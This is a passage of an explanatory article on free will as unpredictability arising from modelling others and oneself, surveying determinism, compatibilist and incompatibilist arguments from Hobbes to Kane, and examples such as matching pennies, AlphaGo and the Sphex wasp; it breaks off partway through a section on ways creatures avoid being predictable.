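# Free Will as Unpredictability Produced by Modelling Others and Oneself

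## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Free will is, roughly, the ability to choose between courses of action and to control one's conduct in the way that praise and blame require. Philosophers have long worried that physical law leaves no room for it. If the state of the world before a woman's birth settles everything she will do, it is hard to see how her choices are up to her. Some philosophers and scientists reply that free will needs no exception to physical law. One such reply, the social-predictive account, starts from the fact that people and many other animals live among creatures that try to predict them.

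The social-predictive account explains free will in steps. Ben tries to predict Ann, perhaps to cheat her or to work with her. Ann therefore gains by modelling Ben, because knowing what he wants and expects lets her help him or avoid him. Ben is also modelling her, so an accurate model of Ben has to include his model of Ann. This gives Ann a picture of herself as someone with beliefs and plans, which she can use to imagine what she might do. For example, she imagines both taking a job in another city and turning it down, compares the two, and acts on the one she prefers. On this account, what we call free will is this process of imagining, comparing and acting.

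The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas has worked out a detailed version of this claim in his book *What Is Intelligence?*. One of its chapters, Antikythera's *Other Minds*, explains why being predictable would put a creature at a disadvantage. A predator that can foresee its prey's every move has in effect cornered it. Perfect predictability is also a drawback among partners, because if the others can foresee everything a partner will contribute, that partner brings nothing they lack.

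### Determinism, and whether freedom can survive it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. For example, if determinism is true and a woman orders tea rather than coffee, her choice follows from the laws and a complete description of the world a century earlier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. A determinist need not believe that. The tea arrives because the woman ordered it, and if she had ordered coffee, the waiter would have brought coffee. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did much to encourage the confusion with predictability by illustrating determinism with an imagined intelligence that knows every force and position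 in nature and so sees the whole future. But no predictor that is part of the world could have the computing power to work out the actual future of a world like ours, and in chaotic systems tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is worthless. Parts of a world without determinism could also be easy to forecast. For example, a casino can estimate its yearly takings whether or not the laws of nature fix each spin of the wheel.

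Compatibilism is the view that a person can act freely even if determinism is true. A compatibilist might call the order of tea free because the woman wanted tea and nobody forced her. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out free will. Incompatibilists argue that if only one order was ever possible, the choice was not up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) connects this worry with a natural picture of choosing, in which a person stands at a fork with more than one path open, whereas determinism leaves only one.

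Incompatibilists disagree about whether anyone is free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), libertarians (in a non-political sense) hold that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false, while hard determinists hold that determinism is true and that we therefore lack free will. Other philosophers think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true.

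Every step in the story of Ann and Ben could happen in a deterministic world. The social-predictive account is therefore compatibilist, like the quite different arguments of Daniel Dennett and Harry Frankfurt. Compatibilists believe that people could have free will even if determinism were true. They don't have to believe that it is true, so Agüera y Arcas can consistently believe that the physical world contains real randomness.

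### Modelling other minds and one's own

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain behaviour by representing what someone believes, wants and intends. For example, a man sees a colleague pick up her coat at noon and expects her to go to the café, because he thinks that she is hungry and that she believes the café is open. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person in difficulty, with bananas out of reach or a heater that did not work, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution. The chimpanzee consistently picked the right one. Premack and Woodruff explained this by supposing that it understood what the person was trying to do. Critics of such experiments reply that animals can rely on learned habits without attributing mental states, and the dispute continues.

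The social-predictive account depends on one detail of the 1978 definition, which says that an individual with a theory of mind attributes mental states "to himself and others". When Premack later explained what he and Woodruff had meant, in a passage quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), he mentioned only attributing states of mind to the other one. Attribution to oneself is easy to leave out of the definition, and most experiments test attribution to others.

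Theory of mind comes in orders, which measure how deeply thoughts about minds are nested. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts of the world, and reasoning of order k+1 as reasoning that models reasoning of order k, whether someone else's or one's own. For example, a pedestrian who thinks "a car is coming" is using zero-order reasoning. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* (Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond, 2018) gives an example of first-order theory of mind, in which a pedestrian steps out because he believes the driver has seen him. The driver uses second-order theory of mind if she brakes because she thinks that he thinks she has seen him.

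Children take years to develop this ability. In a well-known test, a doll called Sally leaves a marble in her basket, and a second doll, Anne, moves it to a box while Sally is out. Until they are between two and a half and four, children tend to say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble is. According to de Weerd and Verheij in *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, most children under about six fail second-order tasks, though adults generally pass them.

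How far adults go beyond the second order is less clear. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites experimental work for the view that people typically stop at the second order, whereas according to Antikythera, readers of *Jane Eyre* routinely handle fourth, fifth and sixth orders. Part of the difference may be that a novelist does much of the nesting for the reader, while a player in a game has to do it alone and under time pressure.

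The second order matters to the social-predictive account because it is where one's model of somebody else first includes a mind like one's own. The braking driver is already representing herself as the pedestrian sees her. Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, a later chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, treats the step from there to considering oneself directly as no great leap. It is still a leap, because the driver has only the pedestrian's picture of her, which may be crude or wrong, and she would need some further reason to build a better one and use it for her own purposes.

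A self-model is a system's representation of its own states, dispositions or future behaviour. A man who knows that he gets irritable when hungry has one. A phone that estimates how long its battery will last also has one in a limited sense, which is a reason not to treat self-models as rare or as proof of freedom.

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own future actions, as opposed to deciding on them. "I'll probably sleep through the alarm" is a forecast, and the speaker's flatmate could make it on the same evidence. If the speaker then says "I'll put the alarm across the room," he is making a decision that only he can make, and the forecast is his reason for it.

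### What "unpredictable" can mean

The word "unpredictable" can mean at least three things, and an argument that switches between them can seem to prove far more than it does.

Randomness is variation that would remain even with complete information about the past. On many interpretations of quantum physics, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random in this sense. Agüera y Arcas treats such randomness as established, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether quantum physics has shown determinism to be false. A coin toss is the usual everyday example of randomness, but a poor one. According to a philosophy page from Lander University, a determinist would say that anyone who knew the coin's exact shape and mass, the force of the throw and the state of the air could predict whether it would land heads or tails.

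The coin illustrates observer-relative unpredictability, which means that a particular predictor cannot forecast a system with the information and computing power it has. The same system may be predictable to another predictor with more of either.

Being unpredictable to oneself is different from being unpredictable to others. A girl at an ice-cream counter may have no idea what she is about to order, even though her brother is certain because he has watched her order pistachio all summer.

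A computer's pseudorandom generator shows that a system can be unpredictable to an observer without any randomness. It starts from a number called the seed and applies a fixed rule over and over. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, the rule gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. If every number from 8 upwards counts as heads and the rest as tails, the output begins tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. Someone who sees only this output will find no obvious pattern and can do little better than guess, but someone who knows the rule and the seed can predict the whole sequence exactly.

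This toy generator repeats itself after sixteen steps, so a patient observer would notice the repetition. Practical generators run far longer before repeating, and the best leave no pattern that an observer could find with any feasible amount of computing. Whatever the generator's size, nothing about it is random, and someone who has the seed can predict it completely even though a passer-by cannot. So the fact that an observer cannot predict a person's behaviour is not, by itself, evidence of a gap in the laws of nature.

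### Matching pennies

Being predictable is a disadvantage in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the sides agree and loses 1 to the other if they differ.

Suppose the other player shows heads 60% of the time and the matcher knows it. Her best reply is to show heads every round. Over 100 rounds she can expect to win 60 and lose 40, so she gains 20, or 0.2 a round, and the other player loses the same amount. At 75% heads the loss rises to 0.5 a round, and at 100% it is 1. An equally strong bias towards tails leads to the same loss, because the matcher then shows tails every round.

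The other player is safe only when showing heads with a probability of 50%. Let p be the chance that this player shows heads and q the chance that the matcher does. The coins agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the matcher's average gain per round is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When p is one half, the first factor is zero, so the gain is zero whatever the matcher does. For any other p, the matcher can choose a q that makes the gain positive. In game theory, a mixed strategy means choosing among actions with set probabilities, so that an opponent cannot exploit a pattern.

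Besides showing heads in the right proportion, a player must make each choice independent of the earlier ones, at least as far as the opponent can tell. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails shows heads exactly half the time but loses every round to anyone who notices. A player who follows a good seeded generator is safe against an opponent without the seed but loses 1 a round to an opponent who has it. So a player needs to be unpredictable to the opponent, and real randomness is just one way to achieve this.

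The game also involves the orders of theory of mind. A matcher who always shows heads has become predictable herself. The other player can work out that she expects heads (first order) and switch to tails. She can work out that he thinks she expects heads (second order) and switch to tails too. This reasoning has no natural stopping point unless a player mixes heads and tails evenly, because deeper reasoning then gives the opponent no advantage.

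*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) discusses a related game, rock–paper–scissors, where the safe strategy is to mix the options at random, playing each a third of the time. A player who does so cannot lose on average, but cannot exploit anyone else's mistakes either. In programming contests for the game, random play earned only an average score. The champion program of 2000 looked for regularities in its opponents' play while allowing that they might be doing the same to it. Experiments suggest that people are poor at producing random sequences, which gives them another reason to model each other in such games.

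### Two claims to keep apart

The claim that free agents are hard to predict is different from its converse, that being hard to predict makes an agent free. The first can be true even if the second is false. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin is as hard to exploit as any player can be, even with no theory of mind. This is a problem for any argument that infers freedom directly from unpredictability.

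The claim that free agents are hard to predict faces an everyday objection. When an honest woman finds a wallet, all her friends know she will return it, yet few people would call her less free. A defender of the claim has to say who is supposed to find free agents hard to predict. A stranger or an opponent might find the woman hard to predict, as might a physicist trying to calculate her movements from the positions of her atoms, even though her friends do not. Agüera y Arcas accepts that difficulty can vary in this way, since he argues that theory of mind lets people predict each other where physics is no help.

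The converse claim is false without qualification, and Antikythera gives a counterexample. Someone who flips a coin to accept or reject each profile on a dating app makes his choices unpredictable both to himself and to his prospective dates, but that is a poor reason to say he exercises free will. From 2015, the engineer Max Hawkins spent two years using a pseudorandom generator to choose where he went, what he ate and whom he met. His decision to live that way may well have been free, but it is much harder to say that he freely chose each meal.

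Supporters of the social-predictive account therefore need the narrower claim that an agent is free when it is hard to predict because it models others and itself. This claim does not count the coin or the generator as free, but critics can reply that the modelling alone explains the agent's freedom and the unpredictability is a by-product.

Whether free agents are hard to predict is largely an empirical question. Experimenters can reward animals and people for varying their behaviour and measure how well they do it, and neuroscientists can try to predict a choice from brain activity before the person makes it. Mathematicians can also prove limits on prediction, for instance when the person hears the prediction and can defy it. But this evidence is of little use without an independent way to tell which choices are free, because predicting a knee-jerk reflex doesn't show that free choices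 are predictable.

Whether being hard to predict makes an agent free is mostly a question for philosophical argument, where one clear counterexample can refute a general claim. Mathematical models are relevant to the narrower version because they can show whether agents that predict one another come to represent themselves or merely become noisy. Surveys can show whether people stop calling a choice free once they learn that someone predicted it, though common usage could be mistaken. Tests of AI systems are relevant to both claims because a programmer can give a system either randomness or a self-model without the other.

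## Compatibilism: the arguments that a determined choice can be free

Thomas Hobbes gave one of the simplest forms of compatibilism in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that a person is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a model of classical compatibilism. A woman who wants to leave a room is free in this sense if she can walk out, and unfree if somebody has locked the door, regardless of where her wish to leave came from. Hobbes compared free action to water running down a channel, which is unobstructed but still has to run that way.

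Water in a channel is easy to predict, so Hobbes did not think that freedom requires unpredictability. A century later, David Hume argued that social life depends on people being predictable. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he observed that a prisoner planning an escape treats the gaoler's stubbornness as just as much of an obstacle as the walls. A craftsman who works alone still counts on the magistrate to protect him and on customers to buy his goods. Hume saw no conflict between this regularity and liberty, which he took to be the power to act or not act as one wills. On his view, the honest woman can return the wallet freely even though her friends all know she will.

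Hobbes's definition is too broad as it stands. A person having severe hallucinations may do exactly what she wants with nobody stopping her, but few people would say she acts of her own free will. The definition also covers only what a person did, and doesn't address the incompatibilists' question of whether she could have done anything else.

### "She could have done otherwise"

Classical compatibilists answered with the conditional analysis, on which "she could have ordered coffee" means "if she had wanted coffee, she would have ordered it". This conditional can be true in a deterministic world, because determinism rules out a different future only given the same past, and if she had wanted coffee, her past would have been slightly different. The analysis also separates what is within a person's power from what isn't. She could have ordered coffee, but not in Hungarian, because she doesn't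 speak it and wanting to would not have helped.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the conditional analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. On her sixteenth birthday her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond puppy, she would have, so on the conditional analysis she could have picked it up. But she couldn't have, because she was incapable of wanting to.

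Most philosophers regard this as fatal to the simple analysis. Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara have since proposed repairing it by asking what a person would do across a range of circumstances if whatever in her underlies the ability stayed the same and worked normally. Danielle's condition is part of what underlies her choices about dogs, so the new test gives the right answer about her. Critics reply that excluding every circumstance in which something interferes with the ability may assume the compatibilist's conclusion.

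### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

Van Inwagen (1975) gave the most influential argument against compatibilism, which doesn't depend on the conditional analysis. He imagined a judge who, under his country's rules, would spare a condemned criminal's life if he raised his right hand at time T. The judge thought it over calmly and kept his hand down. Nobody had tied him up, drugged him or put pressure on him.

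Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics taken together. To be able to "render a statement false" is to be able to do something that would be enough to make it false. The argument, which Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, reprints in full, then runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P. This follows from the definition of determinism.
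2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false, because the world would have been in a different state.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L entail P, then he could have rendered the combination of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered L false, because P₀ concerns only the time before he was born.
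6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Van Inwagen defended the sixth step with a story about a physicist. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but the physicist could build a machine that would make protons do so. Even if she never builds it, "nothing travels faster than light" is not a law, because nobody is able to falsify a law. The argument about the judge applies equally to any other person and any act that person left undone. None of its steps involves prediction, so the conclusion would be the same even if no observer on Earth could predict what the judge would do.

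Compatibilists have attacked several of the steps. In 1981, David Lewis distinguished the ability to break a law of nature, which the judge certainly lacks, from the much more modest ability to do something such that, if he had done it, the laws would have been slightly different. The judge may have had this second ability. Others make the same distinction about the past. A woman who says "If I were dancing on the French Riviera now, I'd be a lot richer" means that she would have needed the money beforehand, not that dancing would make her rich. Similarly, the past would have had to be different for the judge to raise his hand, but raising it would not have caused that difference.

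Michael Slote questioned whether our powerlessness over the past carries over to our actions. We call Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon unavoidable because our actions play no part in it, whereas the judge kept his hand down partly because of his own deliberation. Christian List argues that only one outcome can be possible at the physical level while several are possible at the psychological level. Watson points out that anyone who still accepts the conditional analysis will reject the principle behind step 4.

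Uzquiano, in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, describes the result as a stand-off. Incompatibilists insist on a strict reading of "could have done otherwise", which holds the whole past and all the laws of nature fixed, while compatibilists allow small differences in either. Van Inwagen's argument is convincing on the strict reading, but it does not settle whether that reading is the one that matters when we praise or blame someone.

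### Frankfurt on alternatives and on desires about desires

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) links this principle to the common excuse "I had no choice".

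In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against what Black wants, Black will force him to decide for it, perhaps by hypnosis or by interfering with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do exactly what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concluded that lacking an alternative excuses a person only if he acted solely because he could not have done otherwise.

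The example depends on Black being able to predict what Jones will decide. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. If the example works, a person can deserve blame for a choice that could be predicted from a twitch.

Critics, including Robert Kane, have posed a dilemma about the twitch. If it guarantees the decision, the example assumes a deterministic link between the two, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If it is only a good sign of what Jones will decide, he could still surprise Black, and so he has an alternative. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better version of the case avoids this dilemma. Even a successful version would not prove that responsibility is compatible with determinism, because, as Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility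 and Control* (1982), determinism might threaten responsibility in some way other than by removing alternatives.

In 1971 Frankfurt offered a positive account of free will that distinguishes two kinds of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a therapist may want to feel a craving for narcotics so that she can understand a patient, without wanting the craving to make her take any. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

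On Frankfurt's account, an unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. He acts on the first instead, so he takes the drug, but not of his own free will. A willing addict is equally unable to stop, but he is glad that the craving moves him, so he does act of his own free will. Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions. He doesn't care which desire moves him and follows whichever is strongest. Pomona College's notes on the 1971 paper define having free will as being free to will what one wants to will.

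Frankfurt's account already requires a self-model. A man who wishes he didn't want to smoke has to represent himself as someone with that desire, and he can usually imagine himself without it. But Frankfurt did not explain where the self-model comes from, and nothing in his account requires other people, so a hermit could have second-order volitions. It also doesn't matter whether anybody can predict the agent, since a willing addict may be perfectly predictable.

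Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. If a man can feel alienated from his craving, he can also feel alienated from his wish to be rid of it, and it is unclear why the wish should count as what he really wants. Watson also asked about the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose society has conditioned them to be content with what they want. Their desires may match at every level, but we would still hesitate to call them free.

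### P. F. Strawson on how people treat one another

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson asked what we are doing when we hold someone responsible. If a man treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment is a response to the ill will I see in his action. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes, and they include gratitude, indignation on someone else's behalf and guilt about one's own conduct. To hold people responsible is to be prone to feel these things towards them.

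We withhold these attitudes when an excuse shows that there was no ill will ("he lost his balance"). We also withhold them when we see that the person is a small child, or is too ill for ordinary adult relationships, and we start thinking about how to manage or treat him. Determinism doesn't imply that every injury is an accident or that everyone is incapable of such relationships. Strawson added that the whole practice is part of human society and needs no justification from outside it.

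Strawson's account is therefore social. Resentment requires me to interpret what another person meant, which uses theory of mind. Guilt often involves imagining how the victim sees my action, so the mind I imagine contains a picture of me. The social-predictive account builds on these abilities. However, Strawson gave unpredictability no role, and he associated calculating how someone will behave with the detached attitude we take towards people we no longer hold responsible.

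One weakness of Strawson's argument is that an attitude may be unfair even if we cannot give it up. The attitudes also fit together less neatly than he suggested. Watson described loathing an American Nazi he saw in a documentary, although he did not think moral conversation with the man was possible. He had a strong reactive attitude towards someone whom Strawson's account might place outside the moral community.

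### Dennett: predicting, avoiding and choosing

Daniel Dennett gave prediction a much larger role. His term "the intentional stance" means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. People predict each other this way, and a chess player can predict a chess program this way without knowing its code. Dennett held that anything this method reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, in the sense that matters.

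Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) uses a thought experiment to show how far this sort of prediction can be separated from physics. A person answers ten easy yes-or-no questions for a reward. Once a minute, a radioactive source randomly sets a sign telling her to answer with either buttons or foot pedals. A physicist with perfect knowledge of her body can predict her movements only conditionally, because nobody can know in advance how the sign will be set. Someone who assumes that she is sensible and wants the reward can say at once that she will answer yes to the odd-numbered questions and no to the rest. Dennett admitted that this was "a cheap trick", since the physicist could make an equivalent forecast. But it shows that a person's movements can be random in detail while her actions remain predictable and make sense.

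In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argued that a deterministic world can contain creatures that avoid harm. A man sees a brick flying at his head and ducks. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, and he avoided the brick, so being hit was not inevitable. A critic may object that if determinism is true, the brick was never going to hit him. Dennett replied that avoiding something means preventing what would have happened if one had not acted, which the man did. In an interview with Reason, he called fatalism "determinism with you left out". On this view, a creature becomes freer as it gets better at foreseeing dangers and opportunities, even if others can easily predict what it will do.

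The two-stage model of decision that Dennett set out in the 1978 paper does include unpredictability. When someone faces an important decision, a process in her mind first generates considerations, partly at random. She then rejects some as irrelevant, weighs the others and decides. Dennett's example is a doctoral student who has a week to choose between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. Six considerations occur to her, and she accepts Swarthmore because of them. After she has phoned to accept, a seventh occurs to her, and she realises that it would have made her choose Chicago. Even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences could not have predicted which job she would take, because he could not have known which considerations would occur to her. Yet either choice would have been reasonable given the considerations behind it.

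The model has several attractions. It puts the randomness before the reasoning, where it can be useful, since a coin toss afterwards would only interfere. It suits people who have to decide before they can think of everything. It leaves room for moral education, which can make some considerations more likely to occur to a child without settling what she will do. It helps explain why we feel that we author our decisions. Dennett contrasted long division with finding a proof in geometry, for which a person can take more credit even if thousands of schoolchildren have found it before. The model also gives weight to the decision to stop thinking and act, which a person makes knowing she could have continued.

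Dennett then pointed out that the model does not need real randomness, because a pseudorandom generator of considerations would work just as well. What comes to mind might depend on something as irrelevant as what the student ate for breakfast, and the choice would be just as reasonable and as much the student's own. So the two-stage model is compatible with determinism, although Dennett had originally offered it to libertarians.

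Many others have proposed models of this sort. Information Philosopher, a commentator's website, traces them back to William James in the nineteenth century. Of the compatibilists discussed here, Dennett makes the most use of unpredictability, but even in his model it only supplies what the agent then selects from. The man who flips a coin over each dating profile therefore doesn't qualify as a free agent under this model, because he leaves the selection to the coin.

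### Drescher's two machines

The computer scientist Gary Drescher examined the selecting stage more closely in *Good and Real* (2006) by contrasting two sorts of machine. One has a fixed response to each situation, like a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left whenever it hits something. The other uses a model to predict the outcome of each available action, then takes the action whose outcome it ranks highest. If the owner moves the charging station, a robot of this second sort can work out a new route without a new rule.

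Drescher held that the comparing machine really does choose, even though both machines may be wholly deterministic, because its predictions of what would follow lead it to act as it does. Only one of the actions will happen, but the machine can still compare them by working out what *would* happen if it took each one. Its choosing is not futile even though the outcome is fixed, because the choosing is part of what fixes the outcome.

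Drescher's comparing machine imagines, compares and acts in much the same way that the social-predictive account calls free will. Anyone who has its program and inputs can also predict it entirely, and it works without other agents around it. This casts some doubt on the social part of the account, because if a solitary machine can choose in this way, modelling other minds may be how humans became good at choosing without being necessary for it.

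### Galen Strawson: no one creates the self they choose from

In *Freedom and Belief* (1986) and later papers, Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, gives an argument that applies to all these accounts. A person does what she does because of the way she is. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must therefore be responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that matter. She would have to have chosen to be that way, but she could have done so only on the basis of values she already had, and she would need to be responsible for those too. The regress has no end, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Indeterminism does not help, because a person is no more responsible for a character that came about by chance.

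The best reply is that responsibility does not need a first moment at which a person creates herself. In *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, Vallicella quotes Dennett's comparison with mammals. Every mammal, it seems, has a mammal for a mother, and mammals have not existed forever, so one could "prove" that there are no mammals. The proof fails because mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals, with no first mammal. Similarly, a baby who is responsible for nothing can grow by small steps into an adult who is responsible for a great deal.

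The reply shows that the regress alone does not rule out responsibility. It is less successful against responsibility in Galen Strawson's sense, the kind that could make it just to punish someone in hell forever. It is hard to see how gradual growth could produce that, and while we know that mammals exist, whether anyone is responsible in this sense is the point in dispute. Compatibilists do better to say that our ordinary practices of praise and blame require something more modest. The social-predictive account is in the same position, because someone who models herself can set about changing herself but starts with a mind she did not choose.

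### Pereboom's manipulation cases

Derk Pereboom raises a related worry in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he can respond to reasons, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set.

- Neuroscientists directly control Plum's brain from moment to moment and so bring about his reasoning.
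- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have not interfered since.
- Plum's family and community trained him so strictly in childhood that he was bound to reason in this way.
- Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature led to the same reasoning.

Most people think Plum is not responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to matter, so Plum is not responsible in the last case either.

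Compatibilists can reply that being manipulated differs from being determined by the distant past. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett argued that to control something is to steer it into the states one wants, so the distant past, which has no wants, controls nothing. The neuroscientists do control Plum, because they can foresee what he will do and adjust him until he does what they want. This reply is strongest against the first case and weaker against the second, where the neuroscientists stopped interfering long ago. It also doesn't address a variation in which a machine that came about by accident does to Plum's brain what the neuroscientists did.

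Michael McKenna probably has the best reply, which is to go through the cases in the opposite order. It is far from obvious that an ordinary man in a deterministic world is not responsible for murder. If the differences between the cases don't matter, it should not be obvious that the manipulated man in the first case is not responsible either. This means accepting that a manipulated man may be responsible, which many people find hard to believe. But it shows that Pereboom's cases can't settle the matter alone, because the argument is only as strong as our confidence about the case we start from.

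### Kane's indeterminist alternative

Robert Kane accepts that a person must be an ultimate source of her character, and he tries to show how this is possible. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) he describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that such a conflict causes activity in the brain that makes it sensitive to tiny indeterministic events, so the past does not determine what she will do. Whichever choice she makes, she makes it for her own reasons, and it helps to form the person she becomes. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions. His answer to Galen Strawson's regress is that it can stop at these choices, because the woman's existing character did not determine them.

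The usual objection is that this makes the choice a matter of luck. Two women could be exactly alike up to the moment of decision, yet one stops and the other walks on, and nothing about either woman explains the difference. Kane replies that the businesswoman is trying to do both things at once, so whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. He compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table when it is undetermined whether the blow will be hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, he can't escape blame by saying that it might not have. This is a good answer to the claim that chance always removes responsibility, but it is less clear that chance gives the woman any more control than she would have had if her reasons had determined the choice.

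Unpredictability matters more in Kane's account than in any of the compatibilists' accounts. He holds that nobody could be certain of a self-forming action beforehand, even with complete knowledge of the past and the laws. He does not think this makes the action free, since a decaying atom is unpredictable in the same way. He also thinks some free acts are predictable. Most of what people do comes from a character that is already settled, and they can be responsible for it because of the choices that formed that character.

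His theory also depends on a claim about the brain that would be very hard to check. Dennett predicted that even a complete map of the brain processes behind deliberation would not show whether the unpredictable part was undetermined or only looked undetermined.

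## Free will from modelling others and then oneself

Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives the fullest current version of the social-predictive account in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). Like Drescher, he thinks an agent chooses by comparing imagined futures, but he does not think this is enough for free will, because a machine can do it without any model of itself. He uses a car, a Go program and a wasp to make this point.

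### A car, a Go program and a wasp

DAVE-2 was an experimental self-driving car from the chip company Nvidia. Its neural network turned images from a front-facing camera into steering wheel positions. Nvidia trained it on recordings of people driving but left out lane changes and turns, so it learned only to follow the road. At a T-junction it would presumably take whichever way looked straighter. If the junction and the network were both perfectly symmetrical, it would drive straight off the road.

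A little random noise would solve this problem, but Agüera y Arcas doesn't think a random turn would be a choice. He thinks it only makes sense to ask whether a turn was willed if the driver has a history and is trying to get somewhere, like a woman who turns left at the same junction because her sister lives that way.

The DeepMind program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Before each move, it explored many possible continuations, partly at random, and scored the positions they led to. This made it a comparing machine in Drescher's sense, so on his account it chose its moves. But as Antikythera explains, it considered the board afresh on every turn. It did not adapt to its opponent during a game, and it had no representation of itself as a player. It could still carry out long strategies, because it could find the same strategy again on the next turn if that strategy was still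 the best. Occasionally it failed to do so and lost the opportunity it had been playing for.

Agüera y Arcas qualifies the claim that AlphaGo had no memory. Its input included how long ago each stone was played, and it stored some earlier calculations to save time. Neither gave it a hidden plan or a model of itself.

AlphaGo did not need such a model because both players in Go can see the whole board, and in theory the best move depends on nothing else. Animals rarely have such complete information. *Portia* is a genus of small jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, sometimes by plucking the victim's web to imitate a trapped insect. A *Portia* learns by trial and error which signals work on which species, and it may lose sight of its prey during a detour of up to an hour. To hunt like this, it needs some record of where the prey is, whether the prey has noticed it, and its own hunger.

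The digger wasp *Sphex* shows how learning to predict an animal changes our view of it. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check, then comes out and drags the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside. She put it back at the entrance and went in to check again. He did this forty times, and she never varied her routine. People who hear this tend to stop seeing the wasp as a careful mother and start seeing her as a machine. Agüera y Arcas points out that the wasp hasn't changed, and that the observer has just learned her routine. He concludes that an agent no longer seems like an agent to an observer who can predict it perfectly.

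According to Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, Fabre himself reported that wasps of the same species in another colony stopped repeating the routine and dragged the cricket straight in, one of them after only two or three trials. The naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham later got a similar result with an American *Sphex*. A popular book of 1963 left these exceptions out, and Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made its version famous. Agüera y Arcas mentions in a note that some wasps were not fooled. Keijzer suggests that the story is so catchy partly because people automatically sort what they see into agents and non-agents. If so, the story still supports Agüera y Arcas's point about observers, but it is weak evidence about whether the wasp herself has any agency.

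### Three ways to avoid being predictable

Agüera y Arcas describes three ways for a creature to avoid ending up like the wasp in the story. One is to behave randomly. A moth is slower than the bat chasing it and has a much smaller brain, so the bat could anticipate any plan the moth made. The moth flutters erratically instead. Antikythera's *Cybernetics*, an earlier chapter of the book, traces this behaviour partly to nerve cells, whose timing is never quite regular because it depends on the jostling of molecules. A circuit that amplifies these irregularities works as a random-number generator.

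Learning also makes an animal harder to predict, because the animal then acts on past experiences that strangers don't know about. For example, a woman who crosses the street whenever she sees a terrier will surprise a stranger, but not the brother who was there when one bit her.

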